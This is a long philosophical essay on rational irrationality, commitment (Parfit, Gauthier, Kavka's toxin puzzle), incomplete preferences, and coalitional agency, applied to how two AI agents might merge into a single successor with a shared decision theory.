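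Taking the drug was rational because it gave the family its best chance. The man's actions under its influence are irrational, and he may hurt himself or his children before the police arrive. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The case refutes the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. Both conditions hold while the robber is in the house, but the man's behaviour is still irrational.

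Parfit argues that a theory of rationality can recommend becoming someone who acts irrationally by its own standard without refuting itself. He considers the theory that a rational person does whatever will be best for themselves. In his example, a writer named Kate accepts this theory and thinks that only happiness makes a life go well. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and it often makes her work until she is exhausted and depressed. The theory implies that working so hard is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall, so the theory also implies that she should keep the desire. These two implications are consistent because having the desire and acting on it have different effects.

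Kate says that some of her acts are irrational but that she herself is not, since it would be irrational for her to change. A defender of Dai could use the same distinction to excuse a successor for being the way it is, while admitting that some of its choices are irrational. This conclusion would be much weaker than the one Dai wanted, because the standard theory would still be right about those choices.

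It can also be rational to adopt a false belief about rationality. In another of Parfit's cases, two people who can't deceive each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which allows him to enslave the other. The slave can escape by becoming someone who ignores all threats, but to do this he must come to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. He succeeds, but the man with the bomb later forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. It was rational for him to acquire the belief, because it was a good gamble, but irrational to act on it when refusing to give up a coconut meant death.

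### Judging ways of deliberating

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He compared people who always do what is best for themselves with people who keep fair agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. The second group can expect to do better if enough people are like them and they can usually recognize one another. Gauthier concluded that their disposition to keep fair agreements is rational, and that the choices they make because of it are rational too.

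He developed the argument with a case adapted from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers have crops that ripen at different times, and both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so returning the favour would take work and bring him no benefit. If a rational agent always chooses the act with the best consequences from that point on, a rational farmer won't return it. His neighbour can work this out and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. The first farmer would like to give a sincere assurance to get that help, but he can't sincerely promise to do something he knows he will have sufficient reason not to do.

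The reasoning in Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, goes as follows:

1. A rational way of deliberating is one that best serves the agent's aim, which we can take to be that their life goes as well as possible.
2. A way of deliberating affects the agent's life through the acts it leads to and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
3. We should therefore judge ways of deliberating by all of these effects together.
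4. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating selects it, even if another act would be better for the agent at the time.

Gauthier knew that his opponents would describe the farmer who keeps his word as someone who has rationally made himself irrational. He accepted that this description is consistent, but objected that it requires rational people to outwit their own rationality. He saw no reason to accept such an account if another avoids the problem.

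### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that isolates the disagreement. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink.

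| | Drink the toxin | Don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intend at midnight to drink | $1 million and a day of pain | $1 million |
| Don't intend to drink | A day of pain | Nothing |

Not drinking is better in both rows, so in the afternoon you have no reason to drink. The best result is the million without the pain, but you can't plan for it, because if you plan at midnight to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink and you get nothing. The contract also rules out tricks such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

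Kavka concludes that we can't always intend what we would benefit from intending, just as we can't always believe what we would benefit from believing. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, and you have no reason to drink the toxin. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention simply by deciding to.

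Gauthier thinks that a rational agent can form the intention to drink the toxin, because a rational agent will drink it. Suppose you could win the money by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the bad night, so he argues that it must be rational too.

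But the couch example only shows that it is worth making sure you will drink, which Kavka and Parfit can accept. They disagree with Gauthier about whether it is rational to drink in the afternoon if you are free not to. *On the Rationalist Solution* rejects two arguments that if it is rational to intend to drink, it is also rational to drink. One is that intending to drink amounts to a promise to yourself, but such a promise doesn't oblige you to do anything. The other is Gauthier's, which doesn't rule out that drinking is a case of rational irrationality.

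### Objections and retreats

Gauthier first replied to the robbery case that the man's crazy acts help to convince the robber, so they are useful and any theory would count them as rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts only do harm. But because they come from a state that is useful to be in, Gauthier's view implies that they are rational, which is very hard to believe.

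A second objection, which Parfit credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is to Gauthier's original argument, which started from the standard theory of self-interest and held that it recommends believing Gauthier's theory instead. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. Parfit adds that Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and accepted that the beliefs would remain false despite the reward.

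Gauthier also changed his mind about which dispositions make acts rational. At first, he thought it enough that the agent had good reason to expect a benefit when acquiring the disposition, which meant that it was rational to die rather than give up the coconut. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better. Parfit replies with a version of the case in which ignoring threats saved the former slave's life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him overall, so the revised view still implies that he should refuse to give up the coconut, even though he will then die minutes before he would have been free.

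Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. But then he could no longer defend keeping a promise that one could secretly break, because at that moment it would be better not to be trustworthy.

By 1994, Gauthier had a separate test for assurances. It is rational to honour one if doing so leaves you better off than if you had given no assurance. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth at least that much to you, then learn that the seller would have taken $50. It is still rational to pay, because the purchase is better than no deal. But if you thoughtlessly promise to meet someone when you need to be preparing for an important interview, you may rationally break the promise.

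Threats usually fail this test, because carrying out a threat that didn't work leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allowed someone to carry out a failed threat as part of a general policy of making threats, if the policy is beneficial overall, but not if the harm from carrying out the threat would outweigh all the policy's benefits. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis had treated forming an intention and acting on it as separate questions, noting that forming the intention to retaliate might be the right way to prevent an attack even though retaliating would only add useless harm.

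In later essays, Gauthier gave up the idea that rational agents maximize. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, Hurley explains the change with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Gauthier came to think that the rational choice is not to confess. He found it implausible that people could be fully rational in dealing with each other and still miss a benefit that some of them could have had without making the others worse off.

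This later view would help Dai more than the earlier ones. If a successor carries out a plan that is Pareto-optimal for its principals, it acts as rational cooperators would want. But the view gets this result by including Pareto-optimality in its definition of rationality. Anyone who thought Red and Blue's agreement to try both combinations was spurious would reject that definition for the same reason.

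### From a changed person to a new agent

Kagan's dilemma is less damaging to Dai than to Gauthier. Gauthier used one theory to support a second theory that contradicts it about particular acts. Dai can say that satisfying the standard axioms is enough to make an agent rational but isn't necessary. The principals then count as rational under both the narrow definition and the broad one, so their choice to build an unorthodox successor remains rational whichever definition is correct. But their choice alone doesn't show that the broad definition is correct. Dai still needs some reason to think that being built by rational agents makes the successor rational.

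Being rationally adopted clearly doesn't always make an agent rational. A company may be wise to hire an absurdly stubborn negotiator, but that doesn't make the negotiator reasonable. Similarly, the dean in Gustafsson's money pump might gladly create a candidate with circular preferences. In both cases the agent is useful to someone else, which doesn't make it rational.

The successor in a merger is a new agent, which weakens the comparison with the robbery. The drugged man is irrational partly because he acts against things he cares about, such as his manuscripts. A successor that strictly prefers a coin toss to either outcome need not act against anything it cares about, because its makers gave it that preference. If it is irrational, that must be because of the pattern of its preferences.

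But Gauthier's argument is also somewhat weaker here. He justifies drinking the toxin on the grounds that being the sort of person who drinks it makes that person's own life go better. The successor can't justify its conduct this way, because its makers chose its design for their own benefit, before it existed. If we gave it the aim of serving them well, we would need to judge its conduct by that aim, and the benefit its makers got from creating it would no longer be part of the justification.

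Makers can also choose what a new agent wants, which people can seldom do for themselves. Suppose the man facing the robber could put a machine in charge of the safe instead of drugging himself. A machine that cared only about keeping the safe shut would be as immune to threats against the children as the drugged man. It would also be rational by the standard theory, which is neutral about goals. Similarly, an AI that wanted the billionaire's million could build a successor that liked the idea of drinking the toxin, if the contract allowed it. So makers who can choose a successor's goals will seldom need to make it irrational just so that it resists threats or keeps promises.

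The safe case differs from the robbery because no successor that satisfies Savage's axioms will try both Red's guess and Blue's. In the robbery, the man benefits because the robber knows that threats won't work. Parfit stresses that the crazy acts aren't necessary for this, and calls them unwelcome side-effects of a useful state. Red, by contrast, gains only if the successor tries Red's guess and hands over the contents when it works. The makers therefore want the very acts that Savage's axioms forbid in combination, so we can't dismiss those acts as side-effects.

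The contrast is less sharp from each principal's point of view. The paperclip AI gains nothing from a successor that makes staples after a coin toss. It accepts this only because the staple AI would otherwise refuse to merge, so for the paperclip AI, making staples is rather like drinking the toxin. But drinking the toxin benefits nobody after the scan, while making staples is what the staple AI gave up its resources for. A merger is therefore closer to the harvest, in which one farmer has already helped and is waiting for the other to help in return.

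Even so, Gauthier's 1994 test doesn't fit risky mergers well. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer who gets a neighbour's help and returns it ends up with 8 if he is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8, and with 0 if he isn't. Without help he gets 5. Promising to return the help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for him, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, which is worse than having made no deal, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. The neighbour can foresee this, and so expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, compared with 9 from not helping. They therefore make no deal, although both would have gained from a promise that held in every case.

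Finkelstein argues that risk creates the same difficulty for assurances that Gauthier had noticed for threats, and considers whether we could solve it by counting a chance of a benefit as a benefit. Dai's paperclip case needs a solution of this kind. If the coin lands on paperclips, the staple AI gets nothing, whereas war would have given it a 30% chance of winning. Judged by the outcome, it would have done better not to merge. Gauthier suggests that an agent can treat each risky promise as part of a policy that benefits it overall, but this doesn't help much here, because an AI that stakes everything on one merger has no later bargains in which to make up the loss. The merger works because the principals have already handed over their resources, so it doesn't depend on the loser's willingness to keep its word.

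### Would the successor choose the same design again?

One could instead ask whether an agent who used its decision theory to choose a decision theory would choose the same one. Judging a theory by how well it serves our ends requires a theory of which means to those ends are rational, and that is what is in dispute. But we can at least say that a theory that fails this test seems to fall short by its own standard.

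Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, fails this test. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a game for 20 players who can't communicate. Each can either give every other player $2,000 or take $5,000 for themselves. Each player gets 19 × $2,000 = $38,000 if everyone gives, but only $5,000 if everyone takes. Suppose you care only about your own winnings, and you learn one morning that someone will make 19 exact copies of you overnight and that you and the copies will play the game the next day.

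Once the copies exist, your choice has no effect on theirs, so causal decision theory recommends taking the $5,000. The copies reason the same way, so everyone ends up with $5,000. But today you can still affect their choices, because they will inherit the dispositions you have tonight. If you can turn yourself into someone who gives, all 20 players will give. So causal decision theory recommends becoming someone who won't follow it tomorrow.

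Instead of making a separate commitment for each such game, an agent could change itself once, so that from then on it does whatever it would have committed itself to at the time of the change. But this covers only copies or predictions of its behaviour made after the change. The change would have no effect on copies that already existed, so with those the agent's successor would still take the $5,000. The successor therefore treats copies made before the change differently from copies made after it, even if the games are otherwise identical.

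This is awkward for the view that being rationally adopted makes an agent rational. An agent that already accounted for the link between its choice and its copies' choices would have no reason to build a successor that cared about the date. Both starting agents have consistent preferences, and each would build the successor its own theory recommends, but the two successors would act differently in Monday's game. If rational adoption were enough, both ways of acting would be rational, and there would be no answer to which theory is right.

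A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the theory applies the same standard to both decisions. Changing yourself today causes 20 people to give tomorrow, whereas giving tomorrow costs you $5,000 and brings you nothing. The theory explains why it is useful to be able to bind yourself, and agents do badly because they lack that ability when the game starts. One can therefore believe that causal decision theory correctly describes rational choice and still advise engineers not to build machines that follow it. Parfit would call such a theory self-effacing, because it recommends its own replacement, and he denied that this counts against its truth.

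Self-endorsement also can't be a general requirement, since any theory can fail to endorse itself in a sufficiently odd situation. If a billionaire pays people to stop following their theory, every theory that counts money as a benefit will recommend abandoning itself. Agents can also have reasons to discard permissible preferences. Suppose an AI hates the thought of anyone printing a meaningless string of letters. Blackmailers could threaten to print it, so the AI might build a successor that didn't mind, even though the original dislike isn't irrational under the standard theory. Self-endorsement also does little to show that an agent is rational, because an agent whose only rule was never to change its rules would endorse itself.

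The game with copies is more troubling than the billionaire's bribe because the players' winnings depend only on what they do, not on which theory they hold. It also challenges the agent's theory more directly than a merger does, because the agent prefers a successor that decides differently even though it needs nobody else's agreement. In the merger, Red would most like a successor with Red's own goals and beliefs to control everything. It accepts a different one to get Blue's agreement and resources, which doesn't suggest that Red finds anything wrong with its own way of deciding.

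### Which version of the premise survives?

The robbery rules out the claim that whatever rational agents adopt is rational, but a narrower claim is still plausible. Breaking an axiom doesn't seem to be a fault in itself when three conditions hold. First, rational makers who can choose any design prefer one that breaks the axiom to every design that satisfies it. Second, they prefer it for what it will do rather than for how others will react to it. Third, the successor would choose the same design again if it fully understood the alternatives. These conditions exclude the drugged man, the successor that a bribed maker might build, and the candidate who keeps paying the dean. A successor that meets them could still be irrational for some other reason, but anyone who calls it irrational has to give that reason.

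Dai's first case fails these conditions because the AIs can get the same prospects by tossing a coin and building an orthodox successor for the winner. The safe case does better, because Critch's successor tries both guesses, its makers want it for that reason, and it never wishes to depart from its original policy. But it breaks only Savage's requirement that utility not depend on the state. The surviving premise therefore supports a broader definition of rationality than Savage's, but it doesn't support dropping the independence axiom.

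The predictive conclusion doesn't need any version of the premise that being rationally adopted makes an agent rational. Parfit and Gauthier agree that the man should take the drug, and that it can be rational to make yourself trustworthy. They disagree only about whether to call the acts that follow rational. If an AI chooses its successors for their expected results, both views lead to the same prediction about which ones it will build. Some of those successors may break the standard axioms, and some may even be useful only because others fear them.

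Asking whether such a successor would choose the same design again does help predict whether the design will last. Parfit's drug works until it wears off, but an AI that can rewrite itself may change its design sooner. For example, the successor that pays an outsider to stop it from overriding its coin toss would rebuild itself before the toss to follow the coin, if that cost less than the outsider's fee.

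## Successors that stay divided

All the successors discussed so far combine their principals' interests into one ranking of the options, by adding utilities, multiplying them or shifting weights as evidence arrives. Two AIs could instead build a successor that keeps their interests apart. It might act only when both would agree, or it might contain a representative of each and let the representatives bargain, bid or vote. A successor that needs everyone's agreement violates the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A successor run by internal votes may have no preferences of its own.

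### Acting only when everyone agrees

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the AI researcher John Wentworth and his colleague David use their tastes in pizza as an example. Suppose a successor orders for both of them, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The successor prefers one pizza to another only if both men do. Both rank sausage best and cheese worst, so the successor does too. Of the three in between, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and so does the successor. But David likes anchovy best of the three and John likes it least, so the successor doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni or mushroom.

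The successor's lack of preference between mushroom and anchovy, and between anchovy and pepperoni, isn't indifference. If the toppings in each pair had equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would too, yet the successor prefers pepperoni, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album can't choose between them, and may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

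The successor gives up completeness but keeps independence. If each principal satisfies independence, mixing each of two options with the same third option doesn't change either principal's preference between them, so it doesn't change the successor's preference either. The successor therefore can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. In Dai's paperclip case, the paperclip AI prefers certain paperclips to the toss, and the staple AI prefers certain staples, so the successor doesn't rank the toss against either result.

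The principals can still get a reliable coin toss by adding a rule that the successor keeps its current plan unless everyone prefers a change. Suppose the original plan is to toss a coin and follow it. Both before and after the coin lands, the successor won't switch to paperclips if that is worse for the staple AI, or to staples if that is worse for the paperclip AI. Raising the chance of success with paperclips from 0.90 to 0.91 doesn't change the plan, although it would break the tie that an orthodox successor needs. The drawback of the rule is that the successor will refuse an enormous gain for one principal if it makes the other even slightly worse off.

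This design also handles the safe example. Red and Blue each expect 2.7 utils if the successor tries both guesses and 2 if it leaves the safe shut, so the successor prefers to try both. Because it judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, it doesn't need a compromise prior.

### A set of probabilities and utilities

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, developed a general theory of agents like this, meant to cover both a person who can't rank some options and the preferences that two people share. The agent ranks acts that yield a lottery in each possible state of the world. Its strict preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence, and it can't prefer an act to itself, but it can leave acts unranked.

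They also had to change the continuity axiom. Suppose the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least knows only that Bangkok comes somewhere in between. Bangkok's utility could then be any number between 0 and 1, so the traveller can't rank it against any raffle between the other two cities. Bangkok might be worth 0.995, which is more than a raffle with a 99% chance of Cardiff and a 1% chance of Amsterdam, or 0.005, which is less than a raffle with only a 1% chance of Cardiff. The usual axiom fails because it requires the traveller to consider at least one such raffle worse than Bangkok. Seidenfeld and colleagues required only that preferences still hold in the limit of a sequence of acts.

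They proved that a set of utility functions for acts can represent preferences of this kind. Roughly, the agent prefers one act to another when every function in the set gives it a higher value. With two further axioms, each function breaks down into a probability distribution and a utility that hardly varies between states. The agent is then like a panel of Bayesians, each with their own beliefs and goals, who must all agree that one act is better than another.

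The panel for Red and Blue has only two members because, if utility cannot depend on the state, no third Bayesian agrees with every strict preference the two share. The weighted sums that Critch used do preserve those shared preferences, because they let utility vary with the state. One act is better than another for both principals exactly when it has a higher weighted sum for every weight from 0 to 1. So the divided successor prefers one act to another only when all of Critch's successors would, however their makers divided the bargaining power.

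The theory of preference doesn't determine what to do when options are unranked. One rule allows only options that are best according to at least one pair of probabilities and utilities in the set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane study this rule in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, mainly for agents who are unsure only about probabilities. For the pizzas, the rule allows anchovy and pepperoni and rejects mushroom.

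In a merger, though, the rule can exclude every compromise. Red's favourite plan is to spend one dollar on its own guess and the other on something else for itself, which gives it 4.7 utils in total. Blue's favourite plan is to do the same for itself. Neither one's favourite is to try both guesses, so the rule does not allow a successor with only these two panel members to do that. Two principals would therefore want a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another available option is better for both of them.

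### Can anyone exploit it?

The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that has A. The agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but can't rank a third option, B, against either. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. Gustafsson discusses this pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

The agent's preferences don't force it to make either swap, and the rule of keeping to the current plan prevents both. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that trades only for something it prefers to what it has, like a committee in which every member has a veto. It argues that nobody can exploit such a committee, and points out that one can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two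 for the pizzas.

Wentworth was partly interested in agents whose preferences depend on their history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two states. The traveller can never swap one for the other, so needs no preference between them.

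Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Two markets with the same prices can behave differently if different traders hold the wealth. The traders will never agree to redistribute it, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function. He suggested that a person may also be more like a committee than a single maximizer.

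But a committee that keeps what it has can miss gains. Suppose it has A and knows that it can swap A for B, and then B for A+, an improved version of A. It refuses the first swap because it can't rank B above A, so it keeps A when it could have had A+. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) retells the conversation that led Wentworth to reconsider. The main issue was the difference between an agent that avoids guaranteed losses and one that also takes guaranteed gains.

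Thornley proposed a different policy, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A−. It can still make the two swaps that lead to A+.

This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose between B and C later. The policy could force it to take C against its preference only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. The agent could have foreseen that B and C were both worse than A, so it would never have turned A down.

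The policy makes the agent's choice depend on options it can no longer reach, which Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability forbids. But this is a much smaller departure than resolute choice. A resolute agent sometimes carries out a plan even though it now prefers something else, while Thornley's agent lets its past choices guide it only when it has no preference between its options.

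Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps either. One critic, commenting on *there are no coherence theorems*, thought this gave such agents too much credit, arguing that the market example looks much more like expected utility maximization once traders can also trade across time.

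### Would its makers complete its preferences?

*Why Not Subagents?* retracts Wentworth's earlier claim and argues that a divided agent has reason to complete its preferences. Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza they can swap for anchovy or an anchovy pizza they can swap for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep the pizza they have. David therefore expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 utils and John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

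Before they know which it will be, they could each agree to give up one veto. They would then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David would expect 2.5 and John 2. The contract makes both better off. It also ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

If the second exchange is much more likely than the first, the simple contract is bad for David. If it is three times as likely, for example, David expects 2.5 without the contract and 2.25 with it. They can fix this by randomizing when they sign, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They still have anchovy three quarters of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter. David now expects 2.75, compared with 2.5 without a contract, and John expects 1.5, compared with 1.25.

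The general argument applies whenever an agent prefers A to B but can't rank C against either. The agent can then fill in its missing preferences at random, in proportions that keep the chance of C the same and shift some probability from B to A. If an agent has no gaps of this kind, its options fall into groups that it can rank from worst to best, and a utility function can represent its preferences. On this view, a market without a utility function contains unclaimed profit, because someone could arrange the missing contracts and charge a fee.

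As the post acknowledges, the argument has gaps of its own. In the randomized contract example, David keeps his veto two thirds of the time, so the preferences often remain incomplete and the pair would have to keep looking for contracts. The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that suit both, although they could then bet on their disagreement. For Red and Blue, a contract that included such bets would lead to one of Critch's successors, whose utility depends on the state, rather than one that satisfies Savage's axioms.

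Thornley replied that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to take these gains. It can compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another is at least as good for every principal and better for one, and choose freely among the rest. An agent that sees it can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni will accept the first swap for the sake of the second. If the agent can't look ahead, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The contract argument then works only where the agent can't look ahead but its designer can.

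Even a far-sighted designer may not gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, which it can't rank. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so committing it in advance to A or to B doesn't help.

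For two AIs planning a merger, the two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem. Suppose the successor compares complete policies for everything that might happen, and rejects any policy that is worse for both principals than some other policy. It will pick a Pareto-optimal policy, and every such policy maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. An observer watching it carry out the policy couldn't distinguish it from a successor that maximizes that sum. Its preferences remain incomplete only in that they didn't favour the policy it chose over the other acceptable ones.

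The principals care a great deal which one it chooses, so they have good reason to settle that themselves. A veto is most useful to them in situations they didn't plan for. In such a situation, a successor with fixed weights may sacrifice one principal's interests completely, while a successor that needs both principals' agreement will do nothing that either would object to.

### When the principals are undecided too

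So far each principal has ranked every option, and gaps appeared only when the successor combined their rankings. But principals may also have gaps in their own rankings. The usual Pareto principle then settles few comparisons, because it applies only when every principal has reached a judgment.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura ask what a group should do in such cases. Their extra condition is that the group may consider X at least as good as Y only if at least one member does. Withholding judgment then gives the group some information, because a member who does so has at least some reason not to endorse X.

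In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, can keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to each, or adopt a reform. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other these payoffs are swapped. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. At 0.8 Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and at 0.2 she expects −50, so she reserves judgment, and by symmetry so does Bob. Neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, so under the new condition, the group can't either. But the reform gives them a total utility of −40 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally will prefer the status quo whatever it believes.

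Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, but they agree for incompatible reasons. Ann doubts the status quo because of the high probabilities, while Bob doubts it because of the low ones. Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict the condition to cases where members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake.

Suppose the reform would give Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and −70 each in the second, so that it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob considers those from 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. The usual principle, restricted in the same way, would let the group adopt 0.8 as its only probability and choose the reform, although Ann is undecided and Bob is against it. Under the new condition, for every pair of one probability Ann considers plausible and one Bob does, the group must keep at least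 one weighted average of the two. Because Ann considers 0.6 plausible and Bob considers 0.3 plausible, the group must keep some probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and so it can't favour the reform.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a similar result for members who agree about probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so that each has a set of utility functions. For every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's set must include some weighted sum of the functions picked. Conversely, the usual Pareto principle requires each of the group's functions to be a weighted sum of members' functions, but lets the group discard as many combinations as it likes. Under both conditions, if all members have the same set of utility functions, the group must have that set too.

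A merged successor therefore shouldn't become decisive by ignoring its principals' doubts, but the conditions don't require it to be undecided when its principals are not. If each principal has just one utility function, there is only one selection to respect, so a single weighted sum is enough. A successor can also meet the new condition, even in the case of Ann and Bob, by considering X at least as good as Y exactly when every principal does. This avoids the conflict because the successor never adds up its principals' utilities.

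### Procedures for agents that can't trust each other

A successor that needs unanimous agreement still has to know what its principals want. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an approach, coalitional agency, that starts from the difficulty of finding this out. It treats an agent as a group of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and those may consist of smaller agents in turn. In his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, Ngo says that existing frameworks don't describe very well how agents merge with, threaten and model each other.

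Ngo begins with two expected utility maximizers, each with utility proportional to the amount of cake it gets. As with paperclips and staples, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities either gives one of them all the cake or is indifferent to how the cake is divided. If they toss a coin for the cake, the loser has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo also worries that the only general way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent may lie.

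In the pizza example, David can gain by lying. Suppose sausage is unavailable and the successor chooses the pizza with the highest total utility. If both people report honestly, it orders pepperoni, which scores 5, against 4 for anchovy and 3 for mushroom. If David claims that pepperoni is worth only 0.5 to him, its score drops to 3.5 and the successor orders anchovy. David then gets 3 utils instead of 2, and John gets 1 instead of 3. Fixing the ends of each person's scale in advance doesn't prevent this, because David can tell the truth about cheese and sausage, the ends of his scale, and lie only about pepperoni.

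Ngo concludes that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will want an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each participant does best by following. His example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose, which doesn't require either of them to reveal a utility function or keep a promise. A cutter who divides the cake evenly by their own standards gets half of its value whichever piece the other person takes, and the chooser can always take the piece they prefer.

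This method can still be exploited, though. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally and knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece, and the rest of the chocolate and all the vanilla in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake. Bob still gets at least half of what he values, but Alice gains by exploiting what she knows about his preferences.

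Agents who face many unforeseen decisions can't settle each one in advance, so Ngo thinks they will bargain over which procedure to use. He suggests three for different jobs:

- A prediction market for beliefs. Members buy and sell tickets that pay out if a claim is true, and the price serves as the group's probability.
- An auction for plans. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner collects the reward. Because they pay what they bid, they have no reason to bid more than they expect to gain.
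- A vote for values, since no later event will show who was right. The kind he favours picks one ballot at random, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. A voter can do no better than to name their real favourite.

Ngo hypothesizes that bargaining between utility maximizers will often lead to something like this combination of a market and a vote. We could then treat the market's prices as the agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. As evidence, he cites Critch's theorem, in which principals effectively bet their influence on their predictions, as traders bet their money. He describes the work as vague and tentative.

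The random ballot can secure honest votes but leave both AIs worse off than another kind of successor would. In the paperclip case where neither AI knows which goal will be easier, each would vote for its own goal and succeed with probability 0.35. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would give each a 0.45 chance. Ngo himself has said in another discussion that choosing a leader at random is very far from Pareto-optimal.

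### Friction, or a different kind of rationality?

The first objection in the comments on Ngo's post was that two AIs would surely choose a Pareto-optimal merger, since any other merger could be improved for both. They would then build an expected utility maximizer for a weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss if necessary. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the couple's decisions, their choices will sometimes clash. It would be more efficient for one spouse to make every decision while taking account of the other's interests, but few people would trust anyone with that much power. Couples and countries therefore accept some inefficiency to keep power divided. Ngo thinks agents in this position need a conception of rationality other than Pareto-optimality.

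Dai replied with a method he calls secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman. One AI agrees to let a new machine replace it, and both AIs supervise the building of that machine so that both can see what source code it runs. The original AI then gives the machine everything it owns and shuts down, which leaves the other AI dealing with a machine whose source code it knows. Dai's 2008 merger works in much the same way, so it also handles the case of a loser who wants to back out.

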